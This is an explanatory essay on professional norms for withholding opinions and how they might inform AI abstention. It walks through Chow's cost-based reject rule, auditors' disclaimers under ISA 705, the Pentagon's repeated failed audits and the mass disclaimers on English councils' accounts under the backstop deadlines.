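# Professional norms for declining to give an opinion, and their use as models for AI

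## What it means to withhold an opinion, and when it is worth doing

Auditors, doctors and lawyers all have formal ways of declining to give a judgment. A withheld opinion is a formal statement that the adviser will not give the judgment a client has asked for, or not yet, because the grounds are insufficient.

Suppose a fire destroys a wholesaler's stock and most of its stock records just before the year end. The auditor has to say whether the accounts give a fair picture, but can no longer count the stock and has few records to check. A patient sees a doctor about a cough that began five days ago, with no other symptoms. Most such coughs clear up, but a few turn out to be serious, and on day five the two kinds can look much the same. Two companies plan a merger that escapes tax only if one step counts as an exchange of shares, and neither the statute nor any court has settled whether it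 does.

The same people could put their questions to an AI system. Given the surviving ledgers, a typed description of the cough and a draft of the merger agreement, it could return a confident paragraph on each within seconds. But it would have no better grounds for an opinion than the professional, and in the first two cases its grounds would be worse, because it cannot inspect the warehouse or listen to the patient's chest.

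What it should do then is partly up to its maker. In October 2026 OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that no explicit instruction covers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version requires models to be truthful about what they are uncertain about and to follow relevant professional norms. The three professions have detailed norms for when an adviser cannot tell.

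### Five replies that look alike

In the example of the burned stock, an auditor who replies "I can't tell whether these accounts are right, because I couldn't check the stock" is withholding an opinion. The formal version is the disclaimer of opinion, which auditors use only when any undetected errors could be both material (large enough to affect someone relying on the accounts) and pervasive (spread through the accounts, or fundamental to understanding them).

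An auditor who says "these accounts are wrong" is giving an unfavourable judgment, and needs sufficient evidence to do so. People perhaps confuse this with withholding an opinion because clients may dislike both equally.

"The accounts are probably right, though the stock figure may be off" is a hedged answer. It gives a judgment and a level of confidence, and the reader can act on it. Tax lawyers use a fixed series of phrases for such hedges, including "more likely than not" and "should".

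Someone who says "I'm not an accountant, but these look fine to me" has still given a full opinion. The disclaimer is boilerplate that would be the same whatever the evidence, so it carries no information about this wholesaler.

Finally, the wholesaler might ask for help hiding the fire from its bank, and the adviser might refuse because of the harm this would cause, even if the adviser knows how to do it.

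A quick way to tell these replies apart is to imagine that the stock records turn up intact. A judgment, favourable or unfavourable, would then replace the withheld opinion. The hedge would become firmer or weaker, and the unfavourable judgment would stand unless the records contradicted it. The boilerplate and the refusal would not change.

Research on AI systems has often put most of these under one word, abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as "the refusal to answer a query" and lists five ways of expressing it: saying that the model cannot assist, disputing the question, setting out several views without choosing, answering cautiously with a disclaimer, and declining for lack of knowledge or certainty. The survey's formal model scores a question on whether anyone could answer it, the AI model's confidence, and the question's fit with human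 values, then combines the scores into one number between 0 (answer) and 1 (abstain fully). A zero on any of the three is enough for full abstention. A single number may be convenient for engineers, but it does not show users which score led to the abstention, and they need to know that to decide what to do next.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses "abstention" broadly, but its examples show three different reasons for not answering. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" is beyond the model's knowledge because the novel is invented. The model should turn down a request for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door because it is harmful. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues,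 2026) separates abstention from refusal, as the professions would. Under its definitions, a model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, and it refuses when the request is harmful or disallowed, even if it could comply. This narrower sense of "abstention" is the useful one for a comparison with auditors and doctors.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

"I don't know" has several possible causes, and they call for different responses.

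When missing evidence could still be obtained, the right response is to name it and ask for it. For example, the wholesaler's suppliers may still have copies of their invoices. The *Casino Royale* question is a smaller case, since asking "the 2006 film?" would settle it.

Sometimes the evidence needed for an opinion will only come with time. However carefully a doctor examines a patient on the fifth day of a cough, the doctor can't tell how the cough will be on day fifteen. Doctors handle this with watchful waiting, a planned delay in which they use the course of the symptoms as evidence. Having a plan for the delay is as important as waiting.

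The rule itself may also be unsettled. Even if the merging companies hand over every document they own, the tax question will stay open because no one has decided what the law means. The lawyer can say how strong each reading is, or the companies can ask the tax authority for a ruling or change the deal. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that decide claims for unemployment benefit, also distinguishes a rule that people can read in several ways from a lack of the facts needed to apply it.

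The last source is lack of competence. The evidence is available and the rules are clear, but this adviser cannot apply the rules to the evidence. Waiting or gathering more evidence would waste everyone's time. The adviser should defer, which means passing the case to someone who can judge it.

In practice, these causes overlap. An X-ray today might show what two weeks of waiting would show, so whether the doctor "has to" wait depends partly on what the X-ray costs. An adviser may also find it hard to tell which cause applies. A system that has never encountered *Starlight Reverie* cannot determine from memory alone whether it is an invented novel or an obscure one.

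Machine-learning researchers usually use broader categories. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to make a prediction, distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. In an ambiguous case, the model cannot determine the right answer from the features it has, often because similar past cases had different outcomes. More past cases don't help if they all lack the deciding measurement. A thousand more records of five-day coughs would not help the doctor, but one good test might be enough. A novel case is too unlike anything in the training data, which is a classifier's closest equivalent to a question outside a professional's competence. Many common classifiers learn only the boundary between categories, not how typical a case is, so they can report high confidence even when a case is too unfamiliar for them to judge.

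### Chow's cost rule

Withholding an opinion can also do harm, as when the patient goes home worried or the merger is delayed. The standard way of weighing that harm against the harm of a mistake comes from research on machines that read print. C. K. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) deals with characters spoiled by worn printing or machine noise, and looks for the policy with the lowest expected loss when the machine may reject a character it cannot read. VisionBib's annotated bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* lists this as the first appearance of rejection in a classification problem. In 1970, Chow derived a general relation between error and rejection rates.

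The rule needs three costs. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, sets out the order Chow assumed: an error costs more than a rejection, and a rejection costs more than a correct answer. Let *p* be the chance that the adviser's best answer is right. The expected cost of answering is then

(1 − *p*) × cost of an error + *p* × cost of a right answer,

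and the adviser should answer only if this comes to less than the cost of withholding.

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10, withholding a penalty of 2 and a right answer none. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected penalty for answering is 10 × (1 − *p*), which is below 2 only when *p* is above 80%. An adviser who is 90% sure expects a penalty of 1 for answering and should answer, while one who is 70% sure expects a penalty of 3 and should withhold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the penalty at 1 for an error and *c* for withholding, so the rule is to withhold when the most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. In this example, *c* is 2/10. At exactly 80%, the expected penalties are equal and either choice is acceptable, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out.

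The threshold moves a long way with the costs. If a wrong answer costs 50 and withholding still costs 2, the adviser needs to be more than 96% sure. If withholding costs 5 against an error of 10, the threshold drops to 50%, and on a yes-or-no question the better guess always has at least a 50% chance, so withholding never gains anything. (A test that marks "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer pushes the threshold down to zero.)

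Some mistakes are worse than others, and Hu works out the version with a separate penalty for each kind of error, which yields two thresholds. Suppose the penalty is 10 for calling a serious illness harmless, 4 for treating a harmless one as serious, and 2 for withholding an opinion. The doctor should reassure the patient only if the chance that the cough is harmless is above 80%, treat it as serious only if that chance is below 50%, and otherwise withhold an opinion. A 60% chance that the cough is serious is therefore enough to treat it as serious, but a 70% chance that it is harmless is not enough to reassure the patient.

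All of this assumes that *p* is the true probability, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) observes that in real problems these probabilities are usually unknown, and cites work in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimates were badly off. For example, a system that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time will keep answering, with an average penalty of 3 per answer, when the penalty for declining would have been 2. A partial solution is possible because, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, a system often only needs to rank its cases correctly from most to least reliable. The designer can then set the cut-off by testing it on cases whose answers are already known.

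### Coverage

A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers rather than abstains on. Raising coverage tends to lower accuracy on the questions answered. For example, a system might face 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 60, a 75% chance on each of 20, and a 40% chance on each of the other 20. With the same costs as before, the expected results are these.

| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Total cost |
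|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 80% | 200 |
| Skip the 40% group | 80% | 90% | 120 |
| Answer only the 95% group | 60% | 95% | 110 |
| Answer nothing | 0% | – | 200 |

Chow's rule picks the 60% policy. Answering only the single safest question would probably be more accurate, but such a system would be useless, so an accuracy figure means little without the coverage beside it. If the penalty for withholding were 3 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 70%, and answering the middle group as well would reduce the total penalty from 150 to 140.

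Hu remarks that an application may supply the loss from an error, but that the loss from withholding an answer is generally unknown. In that case, designers can cap the error rate and answer as many questions as the cap allows, or cap the share of abstentions and make as few errors as possible. Chow's 1957 paper already offered the second method as an alternative to assigning a loss to every outcome.

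### What the rule leaves out

Suppose 95% of wholesalers keep honest accounts. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 2 for withholding, Chow's rule favors giving an opinion whenever the chance of being right is above 80%, so an auditor could approve a wholesaler's accounts without opening a ledger. No auditor may do that, because an audit opinion has to rest on evidence about the particular company. A high probability can be accurate and still rest on very little evidence. Afane and colleagues distinguish calibration, which tries to match a model's confidence to its accuracy given the information it has, from the prior question of whether it has enough information to answer at all.

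The rule also uses a single figure for the harm an error does, without recording who suffers it. When a machine misread a character, its owner bore the loss. When a doctor wrongly reassures a patient, the patient is harmed first, and the law may then hold the doctor liable for some of that harm. An adviser who suffers none of the harm from errors but all of the annoyance of disappointed clients will give errors too little weight compared with declining, and will answer too often.

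The rule also doesn't cover what the adviser must say. Hendrickx and colleagues write the output of a rejection as ∅, an empty set, but a person who is refused an opinion needs more than that. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that users interpret an abstention through the reason given for it, and that some of them experience it as losing guidance they rely on. An auditor who disclaims an opinion has to state why.

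Much of the harm from withholding, which Chow's rule treats as fixed at 2, depends on what happens next. If the doctor says only "I can't tell", the patient may ignore a cough that gets worse, and the harm might be 6. With the harm from an error at 10, the doctor would then do better to name the most likely illness whenever its probability is above 40%. If the doctor also says which signs should bring the patient back, and when, the harm may fall to 2, which returns the threshold to 80%. Afane and colleagues make a related point about benefit claims, where they call abstention "a procedural requirement" because insufficient evidence obliges the office to find more. If an AI system abstains and offers the person nothing to do next, its abstention does more harm, and by Chow's arithmetic a guess will then often be the better choice.

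## The auditor's disclaimer of opinion

An audit usually ends with a clean opinion, in which the auditor states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. International Standard on Auditing 705 covers audits in which the auditor cannot give one. Countries adopt it with small local changes. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, revised its version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), in May. The British version, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705* (2016), has the same rules in nearly the same words. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow a separate standard, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 3105*, which differs in a few relevant places.

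### The two questions

An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion first determines whether the evidence shows a material error in the accounts or whether they could not get enough evidence to rule one out.

A scope limitation is an obstacle that keeps the auditor from getting evidence. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a fire destroys the records. The timing of the work can also cause a limitation, as when a company appoints its auditor after the year-end stock count or a legal deadline arrives before the auditor has finished. Sometimes management obstructs the auditor. Missing one procedure doesn't count as a limitation if another procedure gives enough evidence. For example, an auditor who missed the count on 31 December could perhaps count the stock on 10 January and work backwards through the deliveries and sales in between.

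The auditor then asks how far the effect reaches. Even an effect confined to a few items counts as pervasive if those items make up a substantial proportion of the accounts. The answers to the two questions determine which type of opinion the auditor gives.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a material error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
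| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a company has assets of 100 million, and the auditor has set materiality at 1 million, so any larger error counts as material. The company values the stock in one warehouse at 3 million, but nobody counted it, and the auditor has no other way to check it. If the warehouse is empty, the accounts are wrong by three times the materiality figure, but the other 97 million of assets are unaffected. The auditor therefore gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the uncounted stock.

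Now suppose the company has lost its records for 70 million of stock and unpaid customer bills. The possible error covers most of the company's assets, so the auditor disclaims an opinion.

Better evidence would move both cases up a row in the table. If the auditor got into the warehouse and found it empty, the opinion would still be qualified, but the auditor would drop the word "possible" and state the amount. If the auditor found that the 70 million did not exist, the opinion would be adverse. An uncounted shed holding half a million of stock would not change the opinion on its own.

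The standard gives no percentage at which an effect becomes pervasive, so cases between 3 million and 70 million depend on the auditor's judgment. Even the small warehouse could have a pervasive effect, because overstating closing stock by 3 million also overstates the year's profit before tax by the same amount. If the company reported a profit of 2 million, the auditor couldn't rule out a loss without the missing count, and might reasonably call that pervasive.

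When an auditor can't get enough evidence, the choice between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer depends on how much damage an undetected error could do, however unlikely the error is. Under Chow's rule, by contrast, an adviser answers when the chance of being right is high enough. Auditors do consider likelihood, but at an earlier step, when deciding how much evidence is enough.

### When management blocks the evidence

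Management might stop the auditor from watching the stock count, or from writing to customers to confirm what they owe. If this happens after the auditor has accepted the job, and seems likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor has to work through a series of steps:

1. Ask management to remove the restriction.
2. If management refuses, tell the board (unless the board and the managers are the same people) and look for other procedures that would give enough evidence.
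3. If those fail and the possible errors are material but not pervasive, qualify the opinion.
4. If the possible errors could be pervasive, withdraw from the audit, where that is practicable and the law allows it.
5. If withdrawal isn't possible, disclaim an opinion.

When management has caused a pervasive gap in the evidence, a disclaimer is the last resort, after withdrawal. Withdrawal probably comes first because an auditor who stays on is still working for people who choose what the auditor may see. Management's refusal to provide evidence is also evidence about management, so the auditor may need to reassess the risk of fraud. Under the simpler PCAOB guidance, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim when a client significantly restricts the audit.

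Before withdrawing, an auditor must tell the board about any errors found so far that would have affected the opinion. An auditor who resigns from an Irish company must also notify Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, within a month and give the reason, which makes it harder for the company to present the change of auditor as routine. If the work is nearly complete when management imposes the restriction, the auditor may instead finish as much as possible, disclaim an opinion, explain why, and then leave. Auditors of public bodies often cannot withdraw, because the law requires them to continue.

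Most of these steps require someone other than the manager who is withholding the evidence. An AI system given only half the ledgers by a manager can ask for the rest, but it normally has no board or regulator to contact.

### Uncertainty about the future

Uncertainty about the outcome of a large lawsuit against a company is not by itself a reason for its auditor to disclaim an opinion. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor judges whether the evidence that exists now supports management's estimate of the cost, or its explanation of why it cannot make one. If it does, a clean opinion is ordinarily appropriate. That opinion covers whether the accounts describe the lawsuit fairly, not who will win. A scope limitation arises when evidence about the lawsuit exists, or once existed, and the auditor could not get it, perhaps because management threw the files away.

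Paragraph 10 of ISA 705 covers an exception for "extremely rare circumstances" in which the auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but still cannot form an opinion on the accounts as a whole. This happens because the uncertainties could affect one another and their combined effect is unclear.

A shipyard might have a bank loan due for renewal, a lawsuit from a former customer, and a half-built ship whose buyer may cancel. The auditor has read the loan agreement, the lawyers' letters and the sales contract, and the accounts describe each matter fairly. But the bank will probably renew the loan only if the buyer takes the ship, the buyer may cancel if the lawsuit goes badly, and the yard can settle the lawsuit only with the bank's money. Whether to value the yard as a working business or as land and scrap depends on the combined outcome of all three.

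Good evidence on each matter may not be enough. If each of the three has an 80% chance of ending well and they are independent, the chance that all three do is about 51%. If they are linked, it could be anywhere from 40%, when no two ever fail together, to 80%, when they always succeed or fail together. Evidence on each matter separately cannot show where in that range the yard falls.

The same problem could arise for anyone who answers a large question by answering its parts, including an AI system that checks each step of a plan separately. But auditors use this ground very sparingly, and they probably have to, because nearly every business has several uncertainties that affect one another. A looser rule would let an auditor disclaim an opinion on almost any difficult set of accounts.

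### What the auditor must write

An auditor who expects to disclaim an opinion first tells the board, with the reasons and the proposed wording. This gives the board a last chance to dispute the facts or produce the missing evidence.

The report carries the heading "Disclaimer of Opinion". The auditor states that they express no opinion and that there was not enough evidence to support one. The auditor also writes "we were engaged to audit" the accounts instead of "we have audited" them. A separate section gives the reasons. For the company with the lost records, the auditor would use that section to identify the stock and the unpaid bills and explain what happened to the paperwork.

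An auditor who disclaims an opinion still has to report errors already found. If the same company has also overvalued its head office by 5 million, the auditor has to describe that error and, where practicable, give the amount. An auditor who has the evidence to call the accounts wrong has to do so, and may not use a disclaimer as a gentler form of adverse opinion. The PCAOB standard doesn't allow auditors to disclaim an opinion on the grounds that they believe the accounts depart materially from accounting rules.

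The rules also cover phrasing. In a qualified opinion, auditors may not write that the accounts are fair "subject to" some matter, because the phrase is not clear or forceful enough. American auditors also may not write "except for the limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception has to refer to the possible effects on the accounts. This wording describes the auditor's difficulty, but readers need to know which figures may be wrong. A caveat such as "I only had access to some of the documents" has the same weakness in an AI system's answer.

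An auditor who disclaims an opinion has to leave some true information out of the report. An American auditor who disclaims because of a scope limitation should not list the procedures performed, since the list might overshadow the disclaimer. Someone who reads that the auditor checked 400 invoices may be reassured, even though the auditor reached no conclusion. Under ISA 705, the auditor must also leave out the section on key audit matters, which covers the areas that needed most attention, unless the law requires it. Irish law requires it for some companies, including public interest entities. AI systems, by contrast, often describe at length everything they looked at before admitting that they can't reach a conclusion.

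### Why no part may get a clean opinion

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report. Suppose the company with the lost records also has 10 million in the bank, and the bank has confirmed the balance. Even if the auditor is certain about the cash, they may not write in that report that the cash figure is fairly stated.

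According to IAASA, a favourable statement about one item would contradict the disclaimer, and the PCAOB adds that it would tend to overshadow the disclaimer. The company could quote the favourable statement to a lender and leave out the rest. A lender who read the whole report might still give the statement too much weight, because it is the only positive one there. Many items also depend on others. An error in stock changes the cost of sales, and through it profit, tax and the owners' equity, so few items in the accounts are as separate as cash.

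The rule applies only when the auditor disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole. An auditor who arrives after the opening stock count may therefore disclaim an opinion on the year's profit and cash flows and still give a clean opinion on the closing balance sheet. Profit depends on the opening stock, but the closing balance sheet depends on the closing count, which the auditor observed. An auditor can also report on a single item in a separate engagement, with its own evidence and report.

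The ban can keep useful information from readers. The lender would have been better off knowing that the cash was real. Auditors accept that loss because the opinion has a fixed form that many strangers will read, often in a hurry, and auditors cannot correct each reader's misunderstanding. An adviser who can see how a client has understood a partial answer has less need for such a strict rule. An AI system in conversation can sometimes see this too, but if the user pastes its answer into a report for someone else, the system cannot correct that reader's misunderstanding either.

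### Listed companies

How serious a disclaimer is depends on what happens to accounts that carry one. The PCAOB standard includes a sample disclaimer, addressed to the shareholders and board of an imaginary company that didn't count its inventory for two years and no longer has evidence of what some of its property cost. The sample's existence doesn't mean that a listed company can satisfy its regulator with accounts that carry a disclaimer.

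A company listed in the United States generally cannot use accounts with a disclaimer of opinion to meet the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) requirement to file audited accounts. The SEC's accounting rules, Regulation S-X, require the auditor's report to state an opinion clearly, and SEC staff have generally treated a disclaimer as falling short of that. A company with a disclaimer is therefore in much the same position as one that has not filed audited accounts, and may have trouble raising money from the public or keeping its listing. Its managers thus have a strong reason to find the missing evidence before the auditor signs.

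This also helps to explain why disclaimers are uncommon among large listed companies, even though auditors have worked out the form in such detail. The threat has most of its effect before an auditor issues a disclaimer. Seeing what happens when an organisation receives disclaimers year after year requires looking at a body that can't be delisted.

### The Pentagon's audits

The US Department of Defense had its first department-wide audit in 2018 and has never passed one. (It has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), so both names appear in its documents.) Its inspector general, who must be independent of the department when auditing it, is responsible for the audit by law and so cannot withdraw from it.

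On 16 November 2026 the department failed its audit for the ninth year running. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), 14 of its 25 separately audited units passed, up from 11 the year before, and those 14 hold 56% of its assets. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), a summary of the department's own announcement, notes that the figures on assets and liabilities include opinions expected in January and February 2027. The count of 14 probably also includes opinions that had not yet been issued.

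A "failed" audit could mean either an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. In the Department of War's *Financial Section* (2025), the inspector general wrote of the previous year's accounts, "we do not express an opinion on the accompanying financial statements," and warned that they may contain undetected errors that are both material and pervasive. That was the eighth disclaimer in a row, and the ninth failed audit very probably ended in one too.

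The 2025 report follows the standard closely. Accounting firms had disclaimed opinions on 11 units, including the main funds of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Together these units held at least 43% of the department's assets and 64% of its budgetary resources, which is pervasive under any reading of the standard. The inspector general also reported the errors that the auditors had found. One error, of $18.9 billion, arose because the department recorded money for training and equipping partner countries' forces as spent when it moved the money into a trust fund, before anyone had bought anything. The department had also left out a worldwide pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter. The auditors could not quantify that omission because the department had no reliable data on which parts existed or what they were worth.

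The inspector general's online guide, DoW OIG's *DoW Financial Statement Audit*, describes a more basic problem. The department could not produce a complete list of the transactions behind the figures in its accounts. Auditors cannot check millions of transactions one by one, so they test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. However large the sample is, they cannot use it to draw conclusions about transactions missing from the list.

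The passes are weaker evidence about the whole department than their number suggests. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that units with clean opinions held 42.8% of the department's assets in fiscal 2024, but that nearly all of this belonged to the Military Retirement Fund. A pension fund is presumably much easier to check than warehouses of ammunition and spare parts in dozens of countries. Nearly all the assets under disclaimers belonged to the Army, Navy and Air Force. In 2026 the department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, told Reuters that "a majority of assets from the department are on clean opinions". The statement breaks no rule, because each unit has its own accounts and audit report. But the good news about the parts draws attention away from the missing opinion on the whole, which is the effect the ban on partial opinions is meant to prevent.

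### Does a repeated disclaimer still change anything?

For most of the eight years to 2025, the disclaimer seems to have led to little change. In 2025, DoW OIG listed 26 material weaknesses (control failures serious enough to let a material error through) and marked all of them "repeat". The total had fallen from 28 a year earlier, but the department had closed only one weakness, and DoW OIG had merged another into the rest. The number of units with clean opinions stayed at 11. Hurst conceded in December 2025 that the department would not reach a clean opinion without "a significant acceleration of its efforts".

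Congress also kept funding the Pentagon. After the eighth failed audit, Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, pointed out that Congress had just backed more than $1 trillion in military spending. A listed company would have lost access to public investors long before its eighth disclaimer.

In 2026, the Department of War put $200 million into automation and AI tools, and more than 300 of its contract auditors were checking inventories in warehouses around the world, according to Newsroom America. The department announced that an independent examination of the controls in its central data platform had ended in a clean opinion. Three more units passed or expected to pass.

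The eighth and ninth disclaimers probably didn't cause this, since Congress learned much the same from them as from the earlier ones. The deadline is a more likely cause. A law passed for fiscal 2024 requires the department to have a clean opinion by 31 December 2028, which was close by 2026. The administration was also asking Congress for a record $1.5 trillion for defence, and The Straits Times links that request to the department's wish to show lawmakers that it can be trusted with money. The new effort also came with new managers and a new strategy, so nobody can cleanly separate these causes.

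The audits may have helped by showing staff what to fix, although the disclaimer gets the headlines. In 2025 the auditors issued 2,485 separate findings and recommendations to the department's managers, who can act on a finding about one warehouse or one computer system. Eight years of disclaimers would probably have achieved even less if the auditors had stopped at "we do not express an opinion".

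Hurst has called passing the audit "ultimately a time problem", because AI lets auditors test more data. This is true of records that exist but take a long time to check. AI does not help with the F-35 parts that nobody recorded properly, which someone has to count in the warehouse.

Progress will also be harder to track, because the department plans to replace its 25 separate audit opinions with eight. A later count of, say, five out of eight will not be comparable with 14 out of 25. The number of weaknesses still marked "repeat" is probably a better guide to whether the department has changed how it works.

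## Mass disclaimers: English councils and the audit deadlines

The Pentagon's disclaimers all concern one organisation, but auditors in England have disclaimed opinions on hundreds of councils at a time, mostly because they had not finished the audits by a legal deadline.

Close to 500 local bodies in England, including councils and police and fire authorities, must publish audited accounts every year, according to the minister McMahon (2025) in *Local Audit Backlog in England*. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) chooses the audit firm for most of them. PSAA's *Audit Contract Monitoring Report 2023/24* dates the growing concern about late audits to 2019. The backlog peaked at 918 overdue opinions on 30 September 2023, according to CIPFA, the accountancy institute for the public sector. That was nearly two per body, because many bodies were several years behind.

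EY audits about a fifth of the sector. Its report *From reset to recovery* (2026) blames complicated accounting rules, fragile council finance teams, fragmented leadership and a shrinking supply of auditors.

### The backstop dates

The UK government's *Addressing the local audit backlog* (2024) describes how ministers set "backstop" dates in law to clear the backlog. By each date, local bodies had to publish their accounts with whatever opinion their auditors could give. The first date, 13 December 2024, covered all unfinished audits for 2015/16 to 2022/23. The later dates are 28 February 2025 for 2023/24, 27 February 2026 for 2024/25, 31 January 2027 for 2025/26, 30 November 2027 for 2026/27, and 30 November 2028 for 2027/28.

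The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government and also issues guidance to council auditors, had to fit these dates into the ordinary auditing standards. Its *LARRIG 03 Modifications of independent auditor's opinions on the financial statements* (2024) treats a backstop date as a scope limitation imposed by law, so the usual conditions for disclaiming an opinion apply to an auditor who runs out of time.

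Under the NAO's *LARRIG 02 Guidance on the impact of backstop arrangements* (2024), auditors must make reasonable efforts to do the audit rather than wait for the backstop date to pass. Even when a disclaimer is nearly certain, they should do as much properly planned work as they can, starting with evidence that a later auditor might be unable to get. Their contracts also limit when they can resign.

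Unlike a US-listed company, an English council that publishes accounts with a disclaimer has met its filing deadline.

### How many opinions auditors withheld

PSAA publishes the results for the bodies in its scheme, leaving out pension funds.

| Opinion | 2023/24 accounts, at 28 February 2025 | 2023/24 accounts, at 27 February 2026 | 2024/25 accounts, at 27 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 179 | 184 | 183 |
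| Disclaimed because of the backstop | 217 | 243 | 188 |
| Qualified because of the backstop | 8 | 8 | 43 |
| Disclaimed or qualified for other reasons | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Outstanding | 48 | 18 | 36 |
| Total | 459 | 460 | 457 |

At their own deadlines, 2023/24 had 217 disclaimers and 2024/25 had 188. Comparing 188 with the later 2023/24 figure of 243 overstates the progress, because that figure had an extra year to grow. Most late opinions are disclaimers. In the year after the February 2025 deadline, the number of outstanding opinions for 2023/24 fell by 30 and the number of backstop disclaimers rose by 26. If the 36 outstanding opinions for 2024/25 follow the same pattern, that year will end with about 220 disclaimers. ICAEW's *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026), from the chartered accountants' institute, also predicts a final number fairly close to the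 previous year's.

McGovern (2026), McMahon's successor, told Parliament in *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop* that about 45% of bodies had received a disclaimer. Of the published opinions, 9% had moved from a disclaimer to a qualified opinion and almost 3%, only about a dozen bodies, to a clean one. PSAA's figure for disclaimers is lower than the government's, at 41%, probably because PSAA includes outstanding opinions in its total.

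### A disclaimer caused by the clock

An auditor's disclaimer issued because of a deadline shows only that the audit was unfinished, whereas one issued because the records burned also tells the reader something about the accounts. In its guidance on opinions, the NAO warns that a disclaimer caused by a deadline does not necessarily mean the council's managers failed. It also tells readers not to rely on the auditor's work for any part of the accounts.

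Both kinds of disclaimer carry the same heading, so readers have to look further into the auditor's report, which must explain whether the backstop or something else caused the disclaimer. The government asked that councils not be "unfairly judged", and it expected lenders and credit-rating agencies to allow for the circumstances. Wigan Council had a complete audit and a clean opinion for 2022/23, then a disclaimer for the next year. In its *Commentary on the 2023-2024 audit opinion*, it told residents that it was "far from alone".

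The opposite mistake, dismissing a disclaimer that the backstop didn't cause, may be worse. Of the 190 disclaimers on 2024/25 accounts at the February 2026 date, auditors attributed only two to something other than the backstop. A reader who is used to dismissing disclaimers will probably dismiss those two as well.

The causes also become harder to separate over time. If a council misses the backstop for reasons of its own, the auditor may decide that management, rather than the law, is now limiting the audit. EY found that readiness for audit was the clearest difference between councils that were recovering and those falling behind, though an audit firm has some interest in saying so. But EY also focused its early effort on the councils most likely to recover, so whether a council got a disclaimer depended partly on EY's priorities. As the easier cases recover, a disclaimer will become a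 stronger sign of trouble at the councils that still get one.

Any adviser who handles many cases under a time limit could run into this, including an AI system with a fixed budget of computing time for each question. If the system ran out of time, the user can allow more, but that won't help if the evidence doesn't exist. If the system says "I can't determine this" in both cases, the user can't tell whether more time would help.

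### How one disclaimer leads to the next

An auditor normally takes last year's audited closing figures as this year's starting point and checks what changed. Suppose a council's general fund, the reserve it can spend on services, opened the year at £20 million and grew by £2 million. If last year's audit ended in a disclaimer, the £20 million was never confirmed, so the auditor can't tell whether the fund holds £22 million even after checking all of the £2 million increase.

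Assurance is harder to rebuild for some balances than for others, and NAO's *LARRIG 05 Rebuilding of assurance following a disclaimed audit opinion* (2024) asks auditors to consider each balance separately. Auditors can still check some opening figures directly, and the guidance gives priority to cash. For short-term assets and debts, they usually check only the closing figure, which becomes a sound opening figure for the following year. If they can check both the closing figure and the year's movements, they can subtract the movements to get the opening figure. Most reserves are harder because they are the sum of many years' movements and no outsider can confirm them.

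Accounts also show last year's figures beside this year's, so unverified figures from last year can affect the opinion even after the auditor has verified all the current balances. NAO's *LARRIG 01 General arrangements* (2024) gives an illustrative timetable for a council with a disclaimer for 2022/23. If recovery goes to plan, the council would get another disclaimer for 2023/24, a disclaimer or a qualified opinion for 2024/25, a qualified opinion for 2025/26 and a clean one for 2026/27.

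### The Whole of Government Accounts

Withheld opinions on councils' accounts also affect the audit of government-wide accounts. The Treasury combines the accounts of more than 10,000 public bodies into the Whole of Government Accounts, which the NAO audits. For 2022/23, the NAO disclaimed an opinion on them for the first time, because it lacked assurance about so many English councils. The NAO's *Spending watchdog disclaims government's accounts again* reports a second disclaimer, for 2023/24. The NAO disclaimed a third time for 2024/25. *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts* (Dunton, 2026) gives the latest breakdown.

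| What English councils supplied | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate audited data | 43 | 16 | 21 |
| Data without audit assurance | 196 | 224 | 280 |
| No data | 187 | 167 | 107 |
| Total | 426 | 407 | 408 |

The number of councils that supplied no figures fell by 80 over the period, which made the national accounts more complete. The accounts were hardly better audited, though, because when an auditor disclaims an opinion on a council's accounts, the figures the council sends to the Treasury come without audit assurance.

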